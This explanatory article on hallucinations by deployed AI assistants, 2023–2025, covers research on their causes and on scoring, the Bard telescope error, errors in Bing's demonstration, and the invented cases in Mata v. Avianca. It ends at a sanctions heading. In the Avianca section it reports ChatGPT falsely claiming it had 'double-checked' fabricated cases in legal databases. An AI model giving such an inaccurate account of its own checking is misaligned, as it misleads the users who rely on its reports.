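# High-profile hallucination failures of deployed AI assistants, 2023 to 2025

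## What a hallucination is and why assistants produce them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best known, and Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Anthropic's Claude followed within months. All run on large language models, statistical models that generate text a word or part of a word at a time. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, and assistants have often stated false things in the same assured tone as true ones. Several of these errors became famous between 2023 and 2025. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Google's search page advised people to put glue on pizza. Developers have since reported lower error rates for newer models, but new cases have continued to appear in courts and newspapers.

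Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or has no support in any source. The term covers several kinds of failure, and researchers disagree about which errors it includes.

### Kinds of false statement

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama at MIT, though Kalai earned it at Carnegie Mellon. None of the chatbots searched the web, so each answer came from patterns that training had left in the model's parameters. This type of hallucination is called fabrication, in which the model invents something outright, such as a dissertation, court case, quotation or crime.

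Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which can cause another kind of error. A source error is a false answer that repeats or misreads a page the assistant retrieved. If an assistant finds a joke on a forum and presents it as advice, the user gets a false answer even though the assistant didn't invent it.

A citation can also be real but fail to support the claim attached to it. Grounding refers to whether a cited source supports the claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools and counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition. In one example, a Westlaw tool cited a paragraph on filing deadlines that does not exist in the federal bankruptcy rules.

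*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or with the text it is given, and treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even after the Paris games. But if a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is true. The definition therefore covers an assistant's misreading of a web page but not its accurate repetition of the page's errors.

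The term "hallucination" has no settled usage. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many papers grouped confident errors with answers that expressed doubt. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that the two should be separated, but only four said their own work had done this.

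A model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has the right fact. Kim and colleagues also propose testing for this by asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, the model had the fact and the original phrasing failed to elicit it. If none does, the fact is probably missing or out of reach. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, correction worked far better on errors where the model had the fact.

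### How a chat assistant is made

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent writing. Some of that writing is wrong, and a model that imitates it will repeat some of the errors. The text also lacks some facts, and its writers seldom admit to not knowing something. The online essay *Paper close reading* (2026) observes that sentences beginning with somebody's birthday tend to end in a date rather than "I don't know".

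Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues credit methods of this kind with reducing hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters cannot check every fact. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their choices rewards sounding sure.

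Post-training can also damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The last part, retrieval, is optional. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents, and gives them to the model with the question. Magesh and colleagues compare this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. Retrieval helps, but errors can enter at each step. The search may return a page that uses the same words as the question but covers a different subject, or a legal rule from the wrong jurisdiction. The model may then follow its training data where the retrieved text differs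 from it, or combine several passages wrongly. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, although one vendor had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. GPT-4 without the legal databases did worse.

### Why rare facts produce errors

False text in the training data and biased raters would be enough to explain some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

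Their proof compares writing with judging. Suppose a model faces a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random plausible falsehoods, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every text. One simply calls a statement valid if its probability lies above a fixed cut-off. The theorem ties the model's rate of false output to its mistakes in sorting:

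err ≥ 2 × err(sort) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err(sort) is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the frequency of those texts in the training distribution.

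If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones, so sorting is little better than guessing. The sorting error approaches one half, and twice that approaches one. The corrections are small. |V|/|E| is about 0.005, because there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", against 364 false ones. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling would improve its predictions. So a model that has learned from text in which people state birthdays will give one for this person too, and it will nearly always be wrong.

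*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already shown how to estimate the number of such facts, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen exactly once, roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training text estimates how much the text has missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. This problem does not arise for spelling, which follows patterns, or for the capitals of countries, which the text repeats many times.

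The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never err, but it would be a very bad model of its training text, with a large δ, and pretraining selects against that. Post-training can depart from the training text, and Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, said it could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

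The rare-fact argument does not explain why assistants so often invent references, and this gap matters for the court cases. Authors publicise their work, so a book or article usually appears in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists. We would therefore expect few errors about publications, yet invented references are among the most common hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that appeared in *Nature*, and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their lower bound still holds, because it allows for additional errors from other causes.

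Miscounted letters have a similar cause. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, and do not receive the letters within a chunk separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

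Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not removed these errors largely because of how the field scores models. Developers choose between models partly by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 1-in-4 chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the expected score of guessing is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 0) = 0.25. "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better, however small the chance of success. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the expected score of guessing is (1/4 × 1) − (3/4 × 1) = −0.5, and "I don't know" is the better reply.

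With a penalty of L points per error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may well score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

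The proposed remedy is to keep the established benchmarks, penalise errors in them, and state the penalty in the question itself. The 2026 version calls this an open rubric and adds an experiment. Kalai and colleagues took four leading models and applied a simple safeguard: generate two answers, have the same model judge whether they agree, and abstain if they do not. They used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro the safeguard lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric the safeguard improved the score of all four models, with or without a penalty. (Where errors cost nothing, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

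### Four measures and one comparison

A test that allows "I don't know" sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. The conditional hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining when it lacks the right one. Several benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, use the name "hallucination rate" for this figure, which makes it easy to confuse with the error rate.

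OpenAI illustrates the difference with two of its own small models on SimpleQA. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, the report OpenAI published with the model to give its test results and known risks. The last row follows from the three above it.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

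The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gets three questions out of four wrong and almost never declines to answer. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. A program that never answered would score 0, which is better than either model.

In a later run, Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same questions and found error rates of 76.8% and 20.8%. When they told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%, against 79.3% for o4-mini, and its accuracy was 21.8%, against 20.2%. The two models had almost the same stock of facts, so the improvement came from GPT-5-mini answering less often when it lacked the relevant fact. That helps users, because a refusal doesn't mislead them, but a single instruction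 in the prompt undid the improvement.

### Objections to the argument

Some false statements are not guesses made under uncertainty. *Paper close reading*, which covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, describes a chatbot that solves a quadratic equation correctly until the last line, where it drops a minus sign. Many people would call this reasoning error a hallucination. The essay also suggests that human graders and reward models reinforce plausible falsehoods because they cannot spot them. Changing how a benchmark awards points would not fix that, since a penalty only works if the grader recognises the error. The 2026 version of the paper partly acknowledges this problem, noting that many benchmarks use language models as graders and that these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

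A harder objection in the essay is that the leading commercial models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb, which is difficult to explain if the pursuit of those scores sustains hallucination. The essay's author put the paper's own birthday question to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's chatbot invented one three times in a row, but stopped when the prompt gave it the option of saying it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. That seems to leave a more modest claim, that accuracy scores slow progress without preventing it. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy was lower than its predecessor's.

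The remedy has critics. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether stating the penalty changes behaviour, using 12 saved training stages of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the penalty. The four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did somewhat better, abstaining more as the threshold rose. Even so, without the safeguard, all four scored below a program that always abstains at thresholds of 75% and 90%.

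These results do not refute the proposal, because it is meant to change what developers train for, not just their prompts. It is still unclear whether training can instil the behaviour. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training a model to adjust how often it declines to answer according to a stated risk tolerance. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, but it did not consistently follow thresholds absent from those examples.

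Scoring can also reward abstention too much. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a system that never answers could top such a leaderboard while being useless, and recommends reporting the abstention rate and a measure of calibration alongside the score. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model that abstains properly when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when a user simply asks a question, which is how most of the famous errors came about.

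### Two claims to test

People disagree about whether confident fabrication has declined since 2023. Some say each generation of assistants has invented less than the one before. If they are right, error rates on the same test should fall from release to release, and the kinds of failure that made headlines in 2023 should become rare in ordinary use. Others say fabrication has persisted, and that it returns when questions get harder or instructions change, or is replaced by source errors and citations that do not support the text. Both views concern how often assistants confidently state falsehoods. Whether a hallucination is a form of dishonesty is a separate dispute.

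## Bard's telescope error at its launch, February 2023

On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced a rival assistant named Bard. The accompanying advertisement showed Bard giving a false answer about a space telescope. The error became the first famous hallucination of the period, although the public could not yet use Bard.

### The advertisement

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, introduced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) as an experimental service running on a small version of LaMDA, Google's language model for dialogue. He wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web" and that only a group of "trusted testers" would have access at first. The post included an animated clip of Bard at work, which Google also posted on Twitter, calling Bard "a launchpad for curiosity"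 (MSPoweruser, 2023).

In the clip, a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they can share with their nine-year-old. Webb had launched in December 2021. The question suited Google because ChatGPT's public version had no information about events after 2021, as gHacks noted in *Google Bard gives wrong answer during Google's presentation*.

Bard gave three bullet points. It said that Webb had spotted galaxies nicknamed "green peas" in 2023, that Webb had captured images of galaxies more than 13 billion years old, and that Webb "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Bard then correctly said that such planets are called exoplanets and explained the prefix.

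Howell (2023), in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, judged the first two points correct. The third was wrong by 18 years. The Very Large Telescope, which the European Southern Observatory (ESO) operates in northern Chile, took the first image of an exoplanet in 2004. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) describes the planet as about five times the mass of Jupiter and orbiting a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine like a star. Astronomers debated for a year what 2M1207 b was, until new observations confirmed that it was a planet, as ESO announced in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005).

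NASA had a page about the fact Bard got wrong, and an ordinary Google search returned the right answer, according to Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* (2023). So the fact was not obscure, unlike the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

### A possible origin for the false claim

Webb had taken its first picture of an exoplanet, but earlier pictures of exoplanets existed. Kan (2023), in *No, That's Wrong*, suggested that Bard had confused Webb's first picture with the first ever taken. A September 2022 NASA post begins "For the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope" to photograph an exoplanet directly (NASA, 2022). The sentence is true if "for the first time" refers to the use of Webb, but a reader who takes it to refer to photographing an exoplanet would arrive at Bard's false claim. Bruce Macintosh, an astronomer who had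 imaged an exoplanet 14 years before Webb's launch, also thought that NASA's "ambiguous" press releases might have contributed to the error.

The "green peas" lend this some support. NASA released that finding on 9 January 2023 (NASA video page, 2023), only four weeks before the advertisement. Bard evidently had access to recent text about Webb, so it could well have had the older announcement too.

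The explanation is still conjecture, because Google gave no cause in its public statement and outsiders could not inspect the text behind Bard's answer. The NASA post also contains enough information to prevent the mistake. It mentions near the end that Hubble had already taken direct images of exoplanets, and it credits the Very Large Telescope with discovering this planet, HIP 65426 b, in 2017. Bard might equally have produced the claim without drawing on any announcement, since "first" is a common word in text about new telescopes.

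People made similar mistakes while correcting Bard. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that the Very Large Telescope "discovered" the first exoplanet in 2004, but the telescope had actually taken the first picture of one. The space newsletter Payload blamed Bard's phrasing, then wrongly added that nobody had imaged HIP 65426 b before Webb.

### Who noticed

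Astronomers found the error within about a day. On Tuesday, 7 February, the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay replied on Twitter that the credit belonged to a 2004 team using the Very Large Telescope. Isabel Angelo, an astrophysics doctoral student, wrote the same day that "a simple google search" would have shown the mistake. Reuters and New Scientist reported the objections, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023). The Reuters report appeared on Wednesday, shortly before Google presented its AI plans in Paris.

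Google spokesperson Jane Park told The Verge that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

The error was a failure of review as well as of the model. Google had selected the example for its own advertisement and published it in two places, so it could have checked the answer before the public saw it, which a company can't do when an assistant invents something in ordinary use. A single search would have exposed the problem. Gordon reports that some employees complained Google had hurried to get ahead of Microsoft, which announced its own AI search a day later. The following Monday, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that mistakes of this kind were why the company had hesitated to announce a competitor to ChatGPT.

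### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on Wednesday, 8 February. Reports of the percentage fall differ mainly because journalists checked the share price at different times. Bloomberg's *Alphabet falls most in three months on Bard accuracy concerns* (2023) reported a 9% fall, to $98.40, at 11:26 a.m. in New York. Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, put it at nearly 8% around midday. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) gave a full-day loss of 7.7%. Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrote that the fall balanced out by the close, which is inconsistent with the 7.7% loss.

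Some of the loss reflected a fall in the wider market. The Nasdaq index fell 1.66% that day as officials of the US central bank warned of further interest rate rises, as Valetkevitch (2023) reported in *US STOCKS-Wall St ends lower after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*. Subtracting the index's fall from Alphabet's leaves about six percentage points, or just under $80 billion. This rough estimate is probably a little low because Alphabet's own fall helped pull the index down.

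That $80 billion reflects all the news about Alphabet, not just the telescope error. Microsoft had announced on Tuesday that it was building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and Microsoft's shares had risen 4.2%. Google's Paris event began at 2:30 in the afternoon local time, an hour before the New York market opened. Google could not complete one live demonstration because the necessary phone was missing, and it later removed the video of the event from YouTube, according to Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts*. Reuters had reported the telescope error shortly before the event, so investors could react to all of this at once when trading began, and the day's share price does not show how much each piece of news contributed.

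Several observers thought investors were mainly worried about Google's search business. Academics writing in The Conversation argued that the botched launch advertisement made investors doubt whether Google could defend its dominance in search. They thought the wrong answer itself was no great problem, since ChatGPT gave wrong answers too. Thursday's trading fits this reading, because the telescope error was already well known when the shares fell by as much as another 5.1%, taking the two-day loss to about $170 billion.

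The stock was also unusually volatile that month. *Where next for Alphabet stock as growth grinds to slowest pace* reports that it rose more than 7% in one day just before the company's quarterly results. The University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023) shows it still up 6.9% for the year on 18 February. The error probably helped set off Wednesday's $100 billion fall, but nobody has shown that it caused all of it.

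### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft presented the new Bing to reporters on Tuesday, 7 February, and opened a limited preview the same day (Microsoft, 2023). Bing searched the web, cited its sources, and displayed a notice that "surprises and mistakes are possible". The presentation contained more errors than Google's advertisement, but the errors drew no attention for almost a week.

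Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, published Bing's errors the following Monday in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog. The worst were in a summary of the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly results and a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Brereton checked Bing's figures against the companies' reports. "Adjusted" figures leave out certain one-off costs.

| Item | Bing's figure | Company's report |
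|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, sales forecast | growth in the low double digits | fall in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing got some figures right, including Gap's net sales of $4.04 billion and Lululemon's cash and inventory. The 37.4% was a source error, because the figure is in Gap's report but as the unadjusted margin, and Bing mislabelled it. The 5.9% and the $0.42 were fabrications, because they appear nowhere in the report, even though Bing was summarising a document that contained the right numbers. The sales forecast was perhaps the most serious mistake, because it turned an expected decline into growth.

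Brereton's other examples are less conclusive. Bing described a handheld pet vacuum as noisy, with weak suction and a 16-foot cord, but the article it cited was about a cordless model and mentioned none of this. A corded version with the same name exists, and the blogger Willison, who had repeated the criticism, apologized to Bing, though the citation still didn't support the description. Bing also called a Mexico City nightclub popular with young people. Brereton doubted this because the club had hardly any recent reviews, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that Bing invented the detail. CNN, in an analysis that Gordon cites, found more answers attributed to sources that did not contain the information.

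Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to correct them. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week, it said it planned to quadruple the grounding data (the retrieved text it passes to the model) for questions about such things as numbers in financial reports. It was also considering a control that would let users choose between precise and creative answers.

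### Why Bard's error became the famous one

By most standards Bing's errors were worse. They were more numerous and concerned money, and Bing made several of them even though it had the correct figures available. Some members of the public could also already use Bing. Yet the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, listed 14 reports on the Bard error and one on the Bing demonstration. The database doesn't include all the coverage, since Fortune, CNBC and CNN also reported Bing's mistakes, but Bard's error did receive more attention.

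Bard's error was much easier to check than Bing's. It was one sentence about a well-known telescope, and some of the astronomers who saw it on Twitter had worked on the subject. Someone had to open two earnings reports and compare the numbers line by line to find Bing's errors, and none of the reporters at the event appears to have done so in time for the first stories. Even Brereton had not set out to look for errors, according to CNBC's *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

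Journalists then put the $100 billion fall in Google's market value in their headlines, which made a minor astronomical mistake look like one of the most expensive errors in history, even though much of the fall may have had other causes. Brereton also complained that the press had already decided Google was rushing to catch up with Bing and making mistakes. Bard's error fitted that story, while Bing's contradicted it and came to light only after the excitement of the launch had passed.

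An error's fame is poor evidence of how serious it was or how often the assistant made similar ones. Brereton, who had checked, thought Bing was no better than Bard, as far as the limited evidence allowed. The publicity in February 2023 nevertheless made Bing look more reliable.

### The kind of error and Google's response

Bard's claim was a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The available evidence does not show whether Bard misread NASA's announcement, which would make the claim a source error, or had no such text to work from, which would make it a fabrication because it credited Webb with something it had not done.

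Google announced no specific correction to the model. Park promised that Google would combine outside feedback with internal testing so that Bard's answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Pichai had made the same promise in almost the same words in his launch post two days earlier, before anyone had pointed out the mistake. Google also asked staff to help fix Bard's bad responses by hand, according to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. In August 2026, the text of the launch post still described the telescope example, with no correction note.

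The error did not delay Bard for long. By early April, Google had opened it to the public, and Pichai had told the Wall Street Journal that people would be able to ask a language model questions within Google Search, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google later did this with AI Overviews, the search summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza.

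## Mata v. Avianca and the first sanctions for invented cases, 2023

On 1 March 2023, three weeks after Bard credited the wrong telescope, two New York lawyers filed a court document in Mata v. Avianca whose main legal authorities ChatGPT had made up. P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge who heard the case, imposed sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a lawsuit. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) gives the fullest account.

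### A knee injury and a missed deadline

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in February 2022. Avianca moved the case to federal court under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The treaty allows two years to sue, and Mata had taken about two and a half, so in January 2023 Avianca asked Judge Castel to dismiss the claim.

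Mata's lawyers had one possible answer, based on Avianca's bankruptcy. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) notes that the airline filed for bankruptcy in May 2020. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. If this halt also "tolled" (paused) the deadline, Mata might still be in time.

Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman researched the point. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and was not admitted to Castel's court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings. The firm's research service, Fastcase, gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for legal research and assumed was a "super search engine".

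### From case names to whole opinions

Schwartz later gave the court a log of his prompts. He first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled" by the airline's bankruptcy. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, although courts have generally read the treaty as seeking a uniform time limit. It then agreed that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, but cited no cases. When Schwartz asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases", and for more cases, Castel wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

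These prompts were worded as if supporting cases existed. Castel pressed Schwartz on this at the sanctions hearing on 8 June. *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, a live account by the journalist Matthew Russell Lee, reports that the judge asked Schwartz whether he had wanted to know what the law was or had only wanted a case on his side. "It wrote a case for you," Castel told him.

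The 1 March filing quoted from extracts ChatGPT had generated. One was from Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In the invented decision, the court held that a bankruptcy had paused the treaty's deadline, which was the ruling Mata needed. Schwartz did not have the full text of any of the invented decisions. LoDuca read the filing for style and grammar, did not look up any of the cases, and signed it under penalty of perjury.

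Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven by name. The few they could find did not support Mata's argument. Schwartz and LoDuca withdrew nothing. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find them, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by telling the court that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was.

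On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, a sworn statement that Schwartz had written, and attached eight of the nine decisions. Six of the eight were fakes, which now included pages of facts and legal analysis but were still incomplete. Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots showing an arrow button from ChatGPT's interface. LoDuca said he could not find the ninth decision, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which he described as cited in Varghese; both cases were invented.

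The next day Avianca's lawyers told Castel that the docket numbers, which courts use to identify lawsuits, on two of the opinions led to different cases. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not sanction him. On 25 May Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, listed the six cases, wrote that they came from ChatGPT, and accepted the blame for not confirming them.

Willison was unsure that the lawyers had acted innocently throughout. On 27 May he tried to get ChatGPT to expand the Varghese citation into a full account. It sometimes wrote a realistic summary and sometimes replied that it could find nothing about the case. He could believe that the first citations were an honest mistake, but suspected that the April documents might have been a deliberate attempt to cover up that mistake. He acknowledged that ChatGPT might have behaved differently a few months earlier.

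### What the fake opinion got right and wrong

Castel wrote that the fakes had "some traits that are superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions". He then took Varghese apart.

| Detail | In the fake opinion | What Castel found |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham of the Eleventh Circuit | All three are real, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
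| Citation | Volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, page 1339 | Belongs to J.D. v. Azar, from a different court |
| Claim | Susan Varghese sues over the death of George Scaria Varghese | Turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline kept off an overbooked flight |
| Plaintiff's bankruptcy | Filed under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code | Becomes a Chapter 13 case without explanation |

The opinion also broke off without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

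ChatGPT did best on features that thousands of opinions share, such as the layout, the form of a citation, and the names of judges who often appear together. It got details specific to a single case wrong, such as docket and page numbers, much as language models get birthdays wrong when those dates rarely or never appear in their training data.

Castel also checked twelve earlier decisions that Varghese cited. Four do not exist. Two have the names of real cases but false citations. The other six are real and correctly cited, but they do not contain the quoted words or do not support the point for which they were cited. One of them, In re Rimstat, is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. These six are failures of grounding, which a reader could have found only by reading the decisions, not by a quick search for the case name.

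The other fakes had similar faults. Petersen v. Iran Air, supposedly from a federal court in Washington, D.C., confused the city with Washington state and cited itself as precedent.

Castel thought the opening passages of Varghese were enough to make a reader suspicious without checking a legal database, because they start with a dead man's family and then switch to a passenger who missed a flight. At the hearing he asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?" According to Fortune (2023), Schwartz explained that he had thought the confusion came from excerpts taken from different parts of the case.

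### Asking ChatGPT to check itself

Schwartz's affidavit included screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. It said the same about the other cases.

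Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. It had no access to the databases it named, so it produced its claim to have double-checked in the same way as the citation, by generating a likely continuation of the text. Willison guessed that its training data contained many dialogues in which someone asks "are you sure?" and is told that the other person has double-checked. The heading on the screenshot, "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", also suggests that Schwartz asked his question in the same conversation he had used for his research. If so, ChatGPT's earlier statements about Varghese were part of the text it was continuing.

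An independent check needs evidence that could contradict the first answer. A search of the Federal Reporter provides it, because the cited volume has a different case on page 1339. Asking the same model again adds no outside evidence, and if the model wrongly treated a case as real when it wrote the citation, it may well do so again when a user asks about it.

Later tests showed that such a "yes" was weak evidence that a case existed. For *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made up cases with plausible names and citations and asked models whether each was real. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, said yes to 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases, 80% of those from appeals courts and 97% of those from district courts. GPT-4 said yes to at most 7%, but it also tended to say no to real cases, so its answers did little to help users tell real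 cases from invented ones.

Asking a model about its own references can help identify invented ones if researchers design the questions carefully. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had several models each generate 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles. For GPT-4, 47% of the titles were invented. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each title existed and used the number of yes answers as a score. Given one real title and one invented title, GPT-4 gave the real one the higher score about 89% of the time. The researchers also asked in three separate sessions who had written each work and compared the answers. For ChatGPT, this worked better than asking directly whether the title existed.

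Even so, Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable". GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it gave the same wrong answer, crediting the book to the people who wrote a real book with a similar title. Schwartz's check was much weaker, because he asked a single leading question after the model had already presented the cases as real.

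These results come from 2023 models. An assistant with web search can now look up a citation, and the accuracy of its answer then depends on the page it finds and how well it reads that page.

Schwartz gave two accounts of when he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. His May affidavit implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he filed the cases. In a declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already "highly suspected" that Varghese was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. By then he had cited the cases and given the court the texts. If the June account is right, ChatGPT's assurances did not cause either false filing. Castel did not decide which account was true, but counted the contradiction against Schwartz.

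### Why Castel imposed sanctions

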